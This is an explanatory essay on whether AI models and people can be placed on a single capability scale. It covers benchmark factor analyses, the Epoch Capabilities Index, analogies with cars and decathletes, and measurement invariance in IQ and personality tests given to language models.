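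Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among those released since. The last figure comes from only four models, and he says in his appendix that four models and four benchmarks are too few for his statistical test.

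A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the first two periods, and it shows the share falling from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes the fall to real divergence between designs, but seven models are still very few, and higher scores could also have lowered the share. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the measured differences in their overall ability shrink, and quirks of particular benchmarks account for more of the remaining variation.

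Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off, in which improving one ability weakens another. But his first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the correlations between these remaining scores will average about −0.25 even if improving one ability never weakens another.

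After accounting for general ability, performance in competition mathematics still correlates with performance in graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlates with writing code (0.53). These correlations seem to reflect narrower abilities below the general one.

### A general factor and specific ones

The studies so far start from each model's total score on each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed how more than 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard answered individual questions. The six benchmarks covered following instructions, mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. Hardy and colleagues specified six possible structures in advance and compared how well each fitted the data.

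| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | One ability per benchmark, each partly due to a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
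| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated specific one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with specific abilities free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between answers, so lower is better. Prediction is tested on answers held back from the fitting. It is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

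Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure. The correlated structure reproduces the known correlations slightly better than the bifactor but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests it has fitted noise. The independent structure predicts well but can't account for the links between benchmarks. A single factor does somewhat worse than the bifactor on both measures. The hierarchical structure performs almost the same as the bifactor, but both contain a general factor and more specific ones.

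They also shuffled the questions at random between benchmarks, and the more flexible structures could still fit well. So the specific factors don't correspond neatly to the abilities the benchmarks are named for. For example, two benchmarks with different names may share a question format that some models handle badly.

The general factor ranks the models much as the leaderboard does, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the two agree far less at the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, though about 90 percent remained within the top tenth. Many of the entries are variants of the same few base models and differ only slightly. The single scale works well for telling strong models from weak ones but not for choosing the best of the strongest.

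### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on the dominant dimension. Its main purpose is to compare models that have not taken the same tests. A benchmark that was hard in 2021 may be too easy to separate current models, and early models would score zero on a current benchmark.

The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. The formula is

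score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. It is higher when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard than when they range from easy to very hard. σ is the *logistic curve*, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The curve is S-shaped, so scores change faster in the middle than near the top or bottom.

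When C equals D, a model scores 50 percent. With α = 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 percent, one unit above it scores 73 percent, and two units above it scores 88 percent. Two models that score 27 and 88 percent on this benchmark are therefore three units apart.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model M scores 73 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second, so it is one unit above the first benchmark and one unit below the second, which makes the second two units harder. Model N has taken only the first benchmark and model P only the second, and each scored 50 percent. P must be two units above N, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that N would score about 12 percent on the second benchmark.

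The real calculation has many more unknowns and no exact solution. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, and GPT-5 scored about 2.65. On Epoch AI's published scale, the same model scores 150.

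Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". Its predictions were good on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but the errors show where the assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

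### Order without distances

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that such an index can roughly order models but argues that it doesn't show how much better one is than another. Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve, which makes the gap between 27 and 88 percent three units, but the data do not establish that the gap is that size.

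A different curve gives different gaps. Suppose scores rise in a straight line by 25 percentage points per unit, the slope of the logistic curve at 50 percent, until they reach 100 percent.

| Rise in score | Gain on the logistic curve | Gain on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

On the logistic curve, going from 88 to 95 percent is about as large an improvement as going from 27 to 50, but on the straight line it is less than a third as large. Both curves put the models in the same order on this benchmark. According to the essay, Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and it fitted their data almost exactly as well as the logistic curve did, so we can't tell from the scores which gaps are right.

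According to the essay, this alone does not change the broad picture much, and the changing benchmarks are a bigger problem. Suppose models really improve by equal steps each year, but the newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. Each step will raise scores by more, so progress will look faster unless the method estimates the slopes correctly. It can do so only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the method can recover only the order of the models.

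The index appears to support claims that AI progress sped up in 2024. That year, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers began releasing many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning. The essay estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so some of the apparent acceleration might come from testing reasoning models on reasoning. The essay calls this far from conclusive, since the slopes might be steeper for other reasons and the method might have accounted for them correctly.

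Equal slopes would give the index a consistent unit. If α were 1 for every benchmark, a gain of one unit would multiply a model's odds of answering any question correctly by the same factor, about 2.7. Chess ratings work this way, since a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. But the unit would measure success on benchmark questions, and a model with 2.7 times the odds of solving a maths problem is not obviously 2.7 times as good at maths. The difference between success and ability matters less in chess, because being good at the game is nearly the same as winning it.

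A measure with a natural unit has the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Minutes are a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

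The index and the horizon show much the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that a one-unit rise on their scale multiplied the horizon by about 40. By that conversion, GPT-5's lead of 1.05 units over GPT-4 means it can do tasks 48 times as long. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and neither is obviously the true measure.

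Intuition does not help much either. Ho and colleagues' method put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the earlier step impressed many people more. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had grown used to gradual releases before GPT-5, or that the oldest models had too few scores. The essay's explanation is that the formula itself produced the gaps.

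The objection applies to claims about how fast or how much AI models improve, such as the claim that progress is accelerating or that one model was a bigger improvement than another. It does not show that the models lack a single scale, because a single scale only requires that they can be put in order.

### Why the scores go together

Release dates account for some of the correlation, since later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's five-benchmark set, a straight-line trend over time explains between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in each benchmark. If time explained 60 percent of the variation in every benchmark and nothing else connected them, each pair would correlate at 0.6 and the first component would capture 68 percent of the total variation.

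If steady improvement over time fully explained the pattern, subtracting the trend would remove it. The component's share would fall to about 20 percent in a large sample, and with 19 models it would rarely exceed about 41 percent by chance. When Krakauer subtracted the trend from his data, the share fell only from 90 to 77 percent, so the trend can't be the whole explanation.

Models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size, which developers measure by the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values that training sets. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor earlier studies found is largely a stand-in for size. He analysed leaderboard results on hard reasoning and language tasks. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that closely followed parameter count, but that factor disappeared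 when he included size in the statistical model.

Hardy and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. After they controlled for who submitted a model and how it was tuned, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about one unit on their general factor. Most of the specific factors showed almost no change, with broad knowledge as the main exception.

Kearns regards size as a design choice that interferes with measuring capabilities. But a general factor that follows size can still reflect a real difference in capability, because larger models answer more kinds of question correctly. Size explains much of that difference. This link is hard to check for the strongest models because companies often keep parameter counts secret. Krakauer could find them for only 13 of his 39 models.

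Another proposed explanation is that language models all learn in the same way. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that training to predict internet text influences performance so strongly that one dimension is enough to describe the models. Shared training can't by itself explain why some models do better than others, but it could explain why a model that does better on one task tends to do better on others. If every developer uses the same kind of training, a model that gets more of it will be better at everything it teaches. Models trained in different ways might not fit a single scale as well.

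Finally, scores on different skills may correlate because developers work on all of them at once. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 4 million dollars on training a model in mathematics and the same amounts on coding, and every extra dollar raises the score in that skill. The company that spends the most will have the best model at both, and the two sets of scores will correlate strongly, even if training in one skill does nothing for the other.

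### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

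AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Epoch AI treats its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding and agentic tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area spread freely to the rest. However, Epoch AI points out that this data might also produce a good deal of general improvement.

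The leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues suggests that both mechanisms operate. Larger models are better across the board, as they would be in the deep world. The results for tuning look more like the contingent world. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, were much better on the specific factor for following instructions, but slightly worse on the general factor and clearly worse on one of the two reasoning benchmarks. The analysis compares existing models, so the tuned ones may also differ in other ways. If tuning caused these differences, developers can improve one ability without improving the rest, which would not be possible in a purely deep world.

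The difference affects how long the single scale will last. In the deep world, the scale reflects something about the models themselves, while in the contingent world it depends on how companies spend their money. In the contingent world, a company that spent everything on a few skills could produce a model that no longer fits the scale. Epoch AI adds that companies would also have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so broad improvement would continue only while they kept investing.

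Epoch AI proposes testing the models on an unusual task that was not in their training. In the deep world, models with high general capability should still do best. In the contingent world, general capability should predict little about the results, since nobody would have paid to train the unusual skill. The models would need to be fairly close in date and size, because almost any test separates a 2019 model from a 2025 one.

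Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, searching existing benchmarks for odd results would be biased, and researchers would have to choose the unusual tasks before seeing any scores.

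## Cars and runners: how a scale can hold within one kind and fail across kinds

Even if AI models can be ranked on one scale and people on another, the two scales need not be the same. A car is faster than any runner on a road, for example, but it can't climb stairs or ladders or get through dense woodland. We can't say whether the car is "above human level at movement" until we list the terrains and decide how much each one counts.

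HackerNoon's *Will cars outpace pedestrians by the end of the century* argues that "a car is not an android that runs fast" but a much simpler machine that can do things people can't, and that the same is true of AI. Kelly's essay makes a similar point with aircraft. An airliner crosses an ocean faster than any bird, but it can't land on a branch.

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post about a paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, compares intelligence with physical fitness. The blogger has no doubt that fitness exists, because the basketball player LeBron James would surely be the better juggler if they both practised for a day. But if fitness meant average performance at a random position in the solar system, everyone from an Olympic champion to someone too ill to stand would score zero, because people can't do anything in outer space.

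### Are some people simply fitter?

Sports scientists have argued about whether there is a general physical ability for almost as long as psychologists have argued about *g*. *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis* (Hands, McIntyre and Parker, 2018) reviews the dispute. Researchers in the 1930s hoped to find one ability that would predict both athletic success and how easily people learn new movements. But when Seashore tested 50 adults on eight fine motor skills in 1930, the correlations between skills averaged only 0.25. In 1961 Franklin Henry found almost no correlation between people's reaction times and the speed of their movements. He later concluded that even agility and coordination are specific to particular tasks. This view is called the *specificity hypothesis*, and it implies that an all-round athlete has many separate abilities.

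The psychologist Edwin Fleishman reached a similar conclusion. In *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness*, Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup (1961) tested 201 Navy recruits on 30 exercises, including push-ups, sprints and throwing a softball, and extracted seven factors. The tests that loaded most heavily on the first factor involved moving or holding up one's own body, such as chin-ups (0.81), push-ups (0.74) and rope climbing (0.67). Body weight loaded at −0.43, so heavier recruits tended to do worse on these tests. Fleishman and colleagues saw no general factor of athletic ability because the correlations were "not uniformly high". Fleishman eventually listed nine physical abilities and eleven others, such as precise control and coordination of several limbs.

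This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it seems, because tests can share a general factor without correlating highly. If every pair of Seashore's eight tests correlated at 0.25, the first principal component would capture 34 percent of the variation, compared with 12.5 percent if the tests were unrelated. Fleishman and colleagues also used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to spread what all the tests share across several factors.

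Later researchers grouped tests into factors and then looked for a general factor behind the groups. Hands and colleagues cite a study of 1,619 ten-year-olds in which a general factor explained 45 percent of the variation, and another of 330 adolescents in which it explained 45.5 percent for boys and 59.5 percent for girls. These figures resemble the 40 to 60 percent usual for mental tests, but they are not directly comparable because analyses of this kind usually explain variation between the groups of tests, which leaves out whatever is specific to each test.

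The choice of tests also seems to matter more for physical ability than for mental ability. Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues gave 80 children, aged about eight on average, two batteries of movement tests, and the total scores correlated at only 0.46. The general factors that Johnson and colleagues extracted from three batteries of mental tests correlated at 0.99 or higher. Part of the difference is that total scores contain more measurement error than factors do, but with a correlation of 0.46, a child could easily rate as well coordinated on one battery and not on the other.

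*Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021), a blog post, compared several batteries of mental tests with several batteries of physical tests. The correlations between tests were almost all positive for both kinds, and somewhat stronger for the mental tests. But dynomight warns against giving this difference much weight, because the mental tests were given to more varied groups of people, and adding some 80-year-olds to a group of 20-year-olds would raise all the correlations.

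### What decathlon results show

A decathlete competes in four runs, three jumps and three throws. *Performance trade-offs and individual quality* reports the personal bests of 611 male college decathletes in the United States. Performances were positively correlated in all 45 pairs of events, with correlations from 0.2 to 0.84, so some athletes in this group are better all-round than others. This is true even though one might expect trade-offs, since sprinting relies on fast muscle fibres that tire quickly and distance running relies on slower ones that do not. The weakest correlations were between the 1,500 metres and events other than the 400 metres.

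Some decathletes may have better bodies for sport, and some may train harder or eat better. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also simulated ten events with three underlying causes. One affected the first five events, another affected the other five, and the third had a small effect on six of the ten. No cause affected every event, yet all ten had loadings of the same sign on the first principal component. Thomson raised the same problem about *g*.

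A trade-off can also exist without making the overall correlation negative. After removing what all the events shared, the researchers estimated a correlation of −0.07 between speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres. On that estimate, physical changes that made a decathlete 42.7 seconds faster over 1,500 metres would make him only 0.064 seconds slower over 100 metres. The researchers caution against treating even this as a real trade-off, because they could not separate the effects of training from those of the body.

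Studies of elite decathletes can give a different impression. *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* (2005) describes an earlier analysis by Van Damme and colleagues of 600 world-ranked decathletes, in which athletes with an outstanding best event tended to do worse overall. Van Damme and colleagues took this to mean that excelling in one event comes at the expense of the others.

*Performance trade-offs and individual quality* criticises their methods and points out that dropping all but the top performers will produce a negative correlation even if there is no trade-off. If only athletes with a high total score qualify, one with a poor shot put must be very good at something else. *Discrimination of decathlon performance type based on competition performance structure* studied 2,717 decathletes who all scored at least 6,800 points, and found four factors, one of which was running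 speed. A group selected by total score will tend to have a weaker general factor than decathletes as a whole, because its members differ less in overall ability.

A general factor therefore describes differences within a particular group. Adding older people can strengthen it, removing weaker athletes can weaken it, and adding machines can change it in more unusual ways.

### Putting people and cars in one group

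Here are invented speeds, in kilometres per hour, for three people and three cars on a road and on rubble.

| | Road | Rubble | First principal component, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 12 | 3 | −0.9 |
| Person 2 | 16 | 4 | −1.3 |
| Person 3 | 20 | 5 | −1.7 |
| Car 1 | 120 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Car 2 | 160 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Car 3 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Among the three people, speed on the road correlates perfectly with speed on rubble, so one number ranks them on both terrains. The same is true among the three cars. But across all six, the correlation is about −0.81, because the cars are much faster than the people on the road and slower on rubble. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

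The last column shows the first principal component for the whole group, with each speed measured in standard deviations from its average. It captures about 90 percent of the variation, but this isn't strong evidence for a single scale of movement. The component gives road speed a positive weight and rubble speed an equally large negative weight, so it mostly measures how much something resembles a car. It also puts Person 3 last, although Person 3 is faster than the other two people on both terrains.

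The two general factors also have different causes. A bigger engine might make one car faster than another, while stronger legs or a healthier heart might make one person faster than another. So a general factor among people and another among AI models would not be enough to put people and models on one scale.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce the reversal, so they don't show that people and AI systems relate in this way. Pooling could also have the opposite effect. If the machines were helicopters, far faster than any person over both road and rubble, the pooled correlation would be strongly positive, even if the helicopters that were fastest over roads were the slowest over rubble. The helicopters would rank above the people by dominance, but the positive correlation would not mean that the two groups shared an ability.

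Without dominance, someone has to choose how to combine the speeds. With a weighted average, Car 2 ranks above Person 3 if road speed gets more than about 3 percent of the weight. But in a 10-kilometre race that includes 1 kilometre of rubble, Person 3 takes 39 minutes and Car 2 takes 63. The person wins whenever more than about 520 metres of the route is rubble, because the car is so slow on it.

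The car has the higher average speed under almost any weighting, but the person has the lower total time on all but the smoothest routes. If the route includes a ladder, the car never finishes, however fast it is elsewhere.

### People built roads for cars

Suppose 2 of the 10 kilometres are rubble. Person 3 finishes in 48 minutes and Car 2 takes just over two hours. If someone paves the rubble, the person takes 30 minutes and the car takes less than 4. The car now wins easily instead of losing badly, though only the road has changed.

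People rearrange the world around whatever their machines do well, as they did on a large scale when they built roads for cars. A ranking based on the journeys people actually make would therefore have favoured cars more after they built the roads than before. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to take the ranking's weights from the real world.

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares AI's effect on mathematics to the effect of cars on cities. Cars were faster than earlier transport but clogged streets built for people, horses and carriages. New roads made fast travel possible, but also brought urban sprawl and congestion. Tao thinks the journals, conferences, mentoring and citations of mathematics are like the old narrow streets. Proofs that AI produces faster than referees can read them will pile up until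 mathematicians change how they check and publish results.

Tao's comparison also allows for losses. Mathematicians gain expertise and other benefits from working slowly on a proof, which a faster route to the theorem may not provide. Similarly, a motorway can get drivers to a town sooner but make the town worse to walk around.

Cars changed transport without ever matching people at walking, so a machine's ability to climb stairs would have been a poor guide to when cities would change. AI could likewise have large effects while it is still worse than people at many things, if enough valuable work suits it or people can reorganise the work to suit it.

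### Where the comparison fails

A car's profile is fixed when it leaves the factory. After a thousand trips over rubble it is no faster there, and probably slower. The remark about LeBron James concerns the ability to get better at a new task with practice, which a car doesn't have. The people who trained to match the chimpanzee Ayumu showed that a ranking of minds has to take learning into account.

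A car also doesn't choose where to go. A driver who reaches a flight of stairs can look for a ramp, walk the rest of the way or decide that the trip isn't worth it. An AI system that can set its own intermediate goals could similarly avoid many of the tasks it does badly.

The most important difference is that people can build what they lack, and a car can't. Human bodies are slow on roads and useless in the air, so people built cars and aircraft. Everyone scores zero in the blogger's joke about the solar system, yet people have walked on the Moon in suits that other people designed. No one could have predicted this from a list of what the human body can do. If an AI system can reason well enough to design tools, write software or persuade someone to help, a list of its current weaknesses may be just as poor a guide to what it can achieve.

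This makes the car a much better comparison for Deep Blue than for a general reasoner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that chess programs lack the data and the architecture to apply their abilities to unrelated problems. They quote Bostrom's view that specialised systems will have many uses, but that further "profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace people in all areas. HackerNoon defines AI as software that outperforms people at the task it was designed for. That definition fits a chess program but leaves out the general machines that concern Bostrom.

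Minds that can learn and build tools still don't all fit on one scale, because two of them may learn different things quickly. But their abilities can change much faster than those of cars, which still can't climb ladders after more than a century on the roads.

In a discussion of *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, one commenter agrees that a single number is not very useful for describing the uneven abilities of current AI models, but expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, the car would be a good comparison only for a short time. The history of cars is not evidence for or against this forecast.

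## Can people and AI systems be scored on the same scale?

A test that measures memory or reasoning in people may measure something else in an AI system, so their scores are harder to compare than the race times of a runner and a car. A stopwatch measures the same thing for both, though the race doesn't settle which is better at getting around.

### When a test means the same thing for both groups

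Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a language model an IQ or personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died. They think the language model's test score has the same problem unless someone first shows that the test works for language models.

The property they want to see is *measurement invariance*. A test has it across two groups if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

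F(X | ξ, G) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the underlying ability, G is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

In the simplest version, the score on a question is α + λξ plus random noise, where ξ is ability. The baseline, α, is the expected score when ability is zero, and the loading, λ, is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Strong invariance requires both α and λ to be the same in the two groups, while a weaker form requires only λ to be the same.

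Suppose people's scores on a memory test follow the formula 2 + 0.5ξ, where ξ is memory ability, so a score of 9 indicates an ability of 14. Suppose also that every language model scores 9, because each can look back at the material it is supposed to remember. For the models, the baseline is 9 and the loading is zero. The human formula would give every model an ability of 14, even though the models' scores contain no information about memory.

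Researchers check for invariance by estimating the baselines and loadings separately in each group. The clearest failures come from questionnaires, which often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues compared 56 language models with large human samples on 29 questionnaires. The two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

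Such a model can still appear to have a normal personality. If it answers 5 out of 5 to everything, scoring turns its answers to the reversed statements into 1s, so its average is 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one standard questionnaire run from about 2.9 to 3.7. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behavior.

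Ability tests are less vulnerable, since a model can't get a high score on them by agreeing with everything. Strict invariance is also a demanding standard. *GYROval* points out that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries, and that researchers disagree about whether comparisons need it.

Measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups, matters more for some purposes than others. If a model passes a bar exam, we can say that it can answer those questions without any theory of mental ability. Invariance matters when someone expects the model to have other abilities that people who pass tend to have, such as interviewing a client.

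### IQ tests for language models

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists marked the models' answers. The human average on each index is 100, and about two in three people score between 85 and 115.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
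|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Fewer than one person in a thousand scores as low as 50 on perceptual reasoning. People who score high on one index tend to score high on the others, so hardly anyone could have GPT-4 Turbo's combination of 150 on one index and 50 on another. Its three scores average 112, which would suggest a person slightly above average at everything.

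The working-memory scores may well be a case of the zero loading in the earlier example. All six models got the maximum on digit span, in which a person repeats a list of digits that an examiner reads out. The person has to remember each digit after hearing it once, but a language model has the whole list in its prompt. In later tests of their own, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used sequences of up to 1,600 items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the correct copy every time. Digit span is informative for people because they can typically repeat only about seven digits, a limit that doesn't seem to apply to language models.

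Their tests also present the same algebra puzzles about balanced scales in both words and pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 percent in words and 28 percent in pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 and 69 percent. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to an architectural bias towards language. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the series, solved 97 percent of both, so whatever caused the gap on these puzzles was not a permanent limit. Scores for spotting what is missing from a picture rose more slowly, from 53 percent for the oldest model to 80 percent for the newest.

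These newer scores can't show how the models compare with people, because the tests have no human norms. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also warn against assuming that a human brain and a machine-learning model are structured alike or solve the tasks by the same mechanisms.

Checking IQ tests for invariance would take a large sample of models, and it is unclear what the sample should represent. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many derived from a few originals. They also ask whether a single model counts as one individual or a population, since it can answer differently depending on its instructions.

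### An index with four axes

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an index that includes people and AI models as test-takers in one calculation. The index is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one capability number.

A single capability score can't reproduce the human results. In that index, a more capable test-taker is predicted to score higher on every benchmark. But most people do very well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have done the opposite. The Lab also built a single-axis version that includes people, but only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Those benchmarks are the main evidence against a single scale, so leaving them out makes one look more plausible than it is.

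In the full version, each test-taker has four abilities, *a*₁ to *a*₄, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + λ₃a₃ + λ₄a₄ − d)

The λs are the positive weights, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. The floor, c, is the expected score from guessing, such as 25 percent when each question has four options.

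An example with two abilities shows the difference this makes. Suppose a person has 2 units of puzzle-solving and none of knowledge, while a model has 2 units of knowledge and none of puzzle-solving. A puzzle benchmark gives puzzle-solving a weight of 1 and knowledge a weight of 0.2, with a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. The person's total is 2 − 1 = 1, for a score of 73 percent, and the model's is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, for a score of 35 percent. On a knowledge benchmark with the two weights swapped, the model scores 73 percent and the person 35 percent.

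The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, like the five-step project that one weak step could ruin. That calculation did not converge on an answer.

The human test-takers are nine tiers:

- average humans, and committees of them
- skilled generalists, and committees of them
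- domain experts, and committees of them
- top performers
- two levels of high-school mathematics students

Their results come from 52 published scores. The table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6 percent full, and a typical test-taker has about six scores, so many different sets of abilities and weights fit the data equally well.

The Lab therefore added assumptions about both people and AI models. It required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It did not rank groups that had no obvious order, such as top performers and committees of experts. It expected each AI model to improve on the previous release in the same family, and by more if more time had passed, but allowed the scores to override this. With both sets of assumptions, all ten runs produced the same set of axes, whereas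 repeated runs without them produced two different sets.

The Lab tested the index by checking how well it predicted scores left out of the calculation, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those scores. When both versions used every benchmark, the four-axis version scored about 1,000 higher than the single-axis version, with a standard error of 33, so the difference is far too large to be chance. This shows that one axis leaves out a lot, but only 52 of the scores come from people, so most of the gain probably comes from predicting AI models better.

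| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best AI models, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI | Probably above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above all nine human tiers |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as programming projects | About level with skilled generalists |
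| Legacy question answering | Older and mostly easy tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken these tests |

If recent trends continue in a straight line, the Lab expects AI models to match the fluid intelligence of domain experts by spring 2027 and exceed that of top performers by mid-2028. It expects their agentic capabilities to exceed those of committees of experts by mid-2027.

A higher score on the science axis doesn't necessarily mean greater scientific ability. Every AI model since 2023 ranks above the human baselines on it, but nobody thinks a 2023 chatbot was a better scientist than a committee of experts. The Lab attributes the ranking to benchmarks that reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, chemists with PhDs scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent, but the chemists can also plan and run experiments, which the test doesn't cover.

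### What the human scores can support

In four of the ten runs, the human tiers were placed differently, on average 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher in fluid intelligence. Those runs imply that AI models will soon pass every human tier in agentic work but are still below average humans at abstract puzzles. The two arrangements fit the scores equally well, so the data do not show whether the best models of August 2026 had passed an average person in fluid intelligence.

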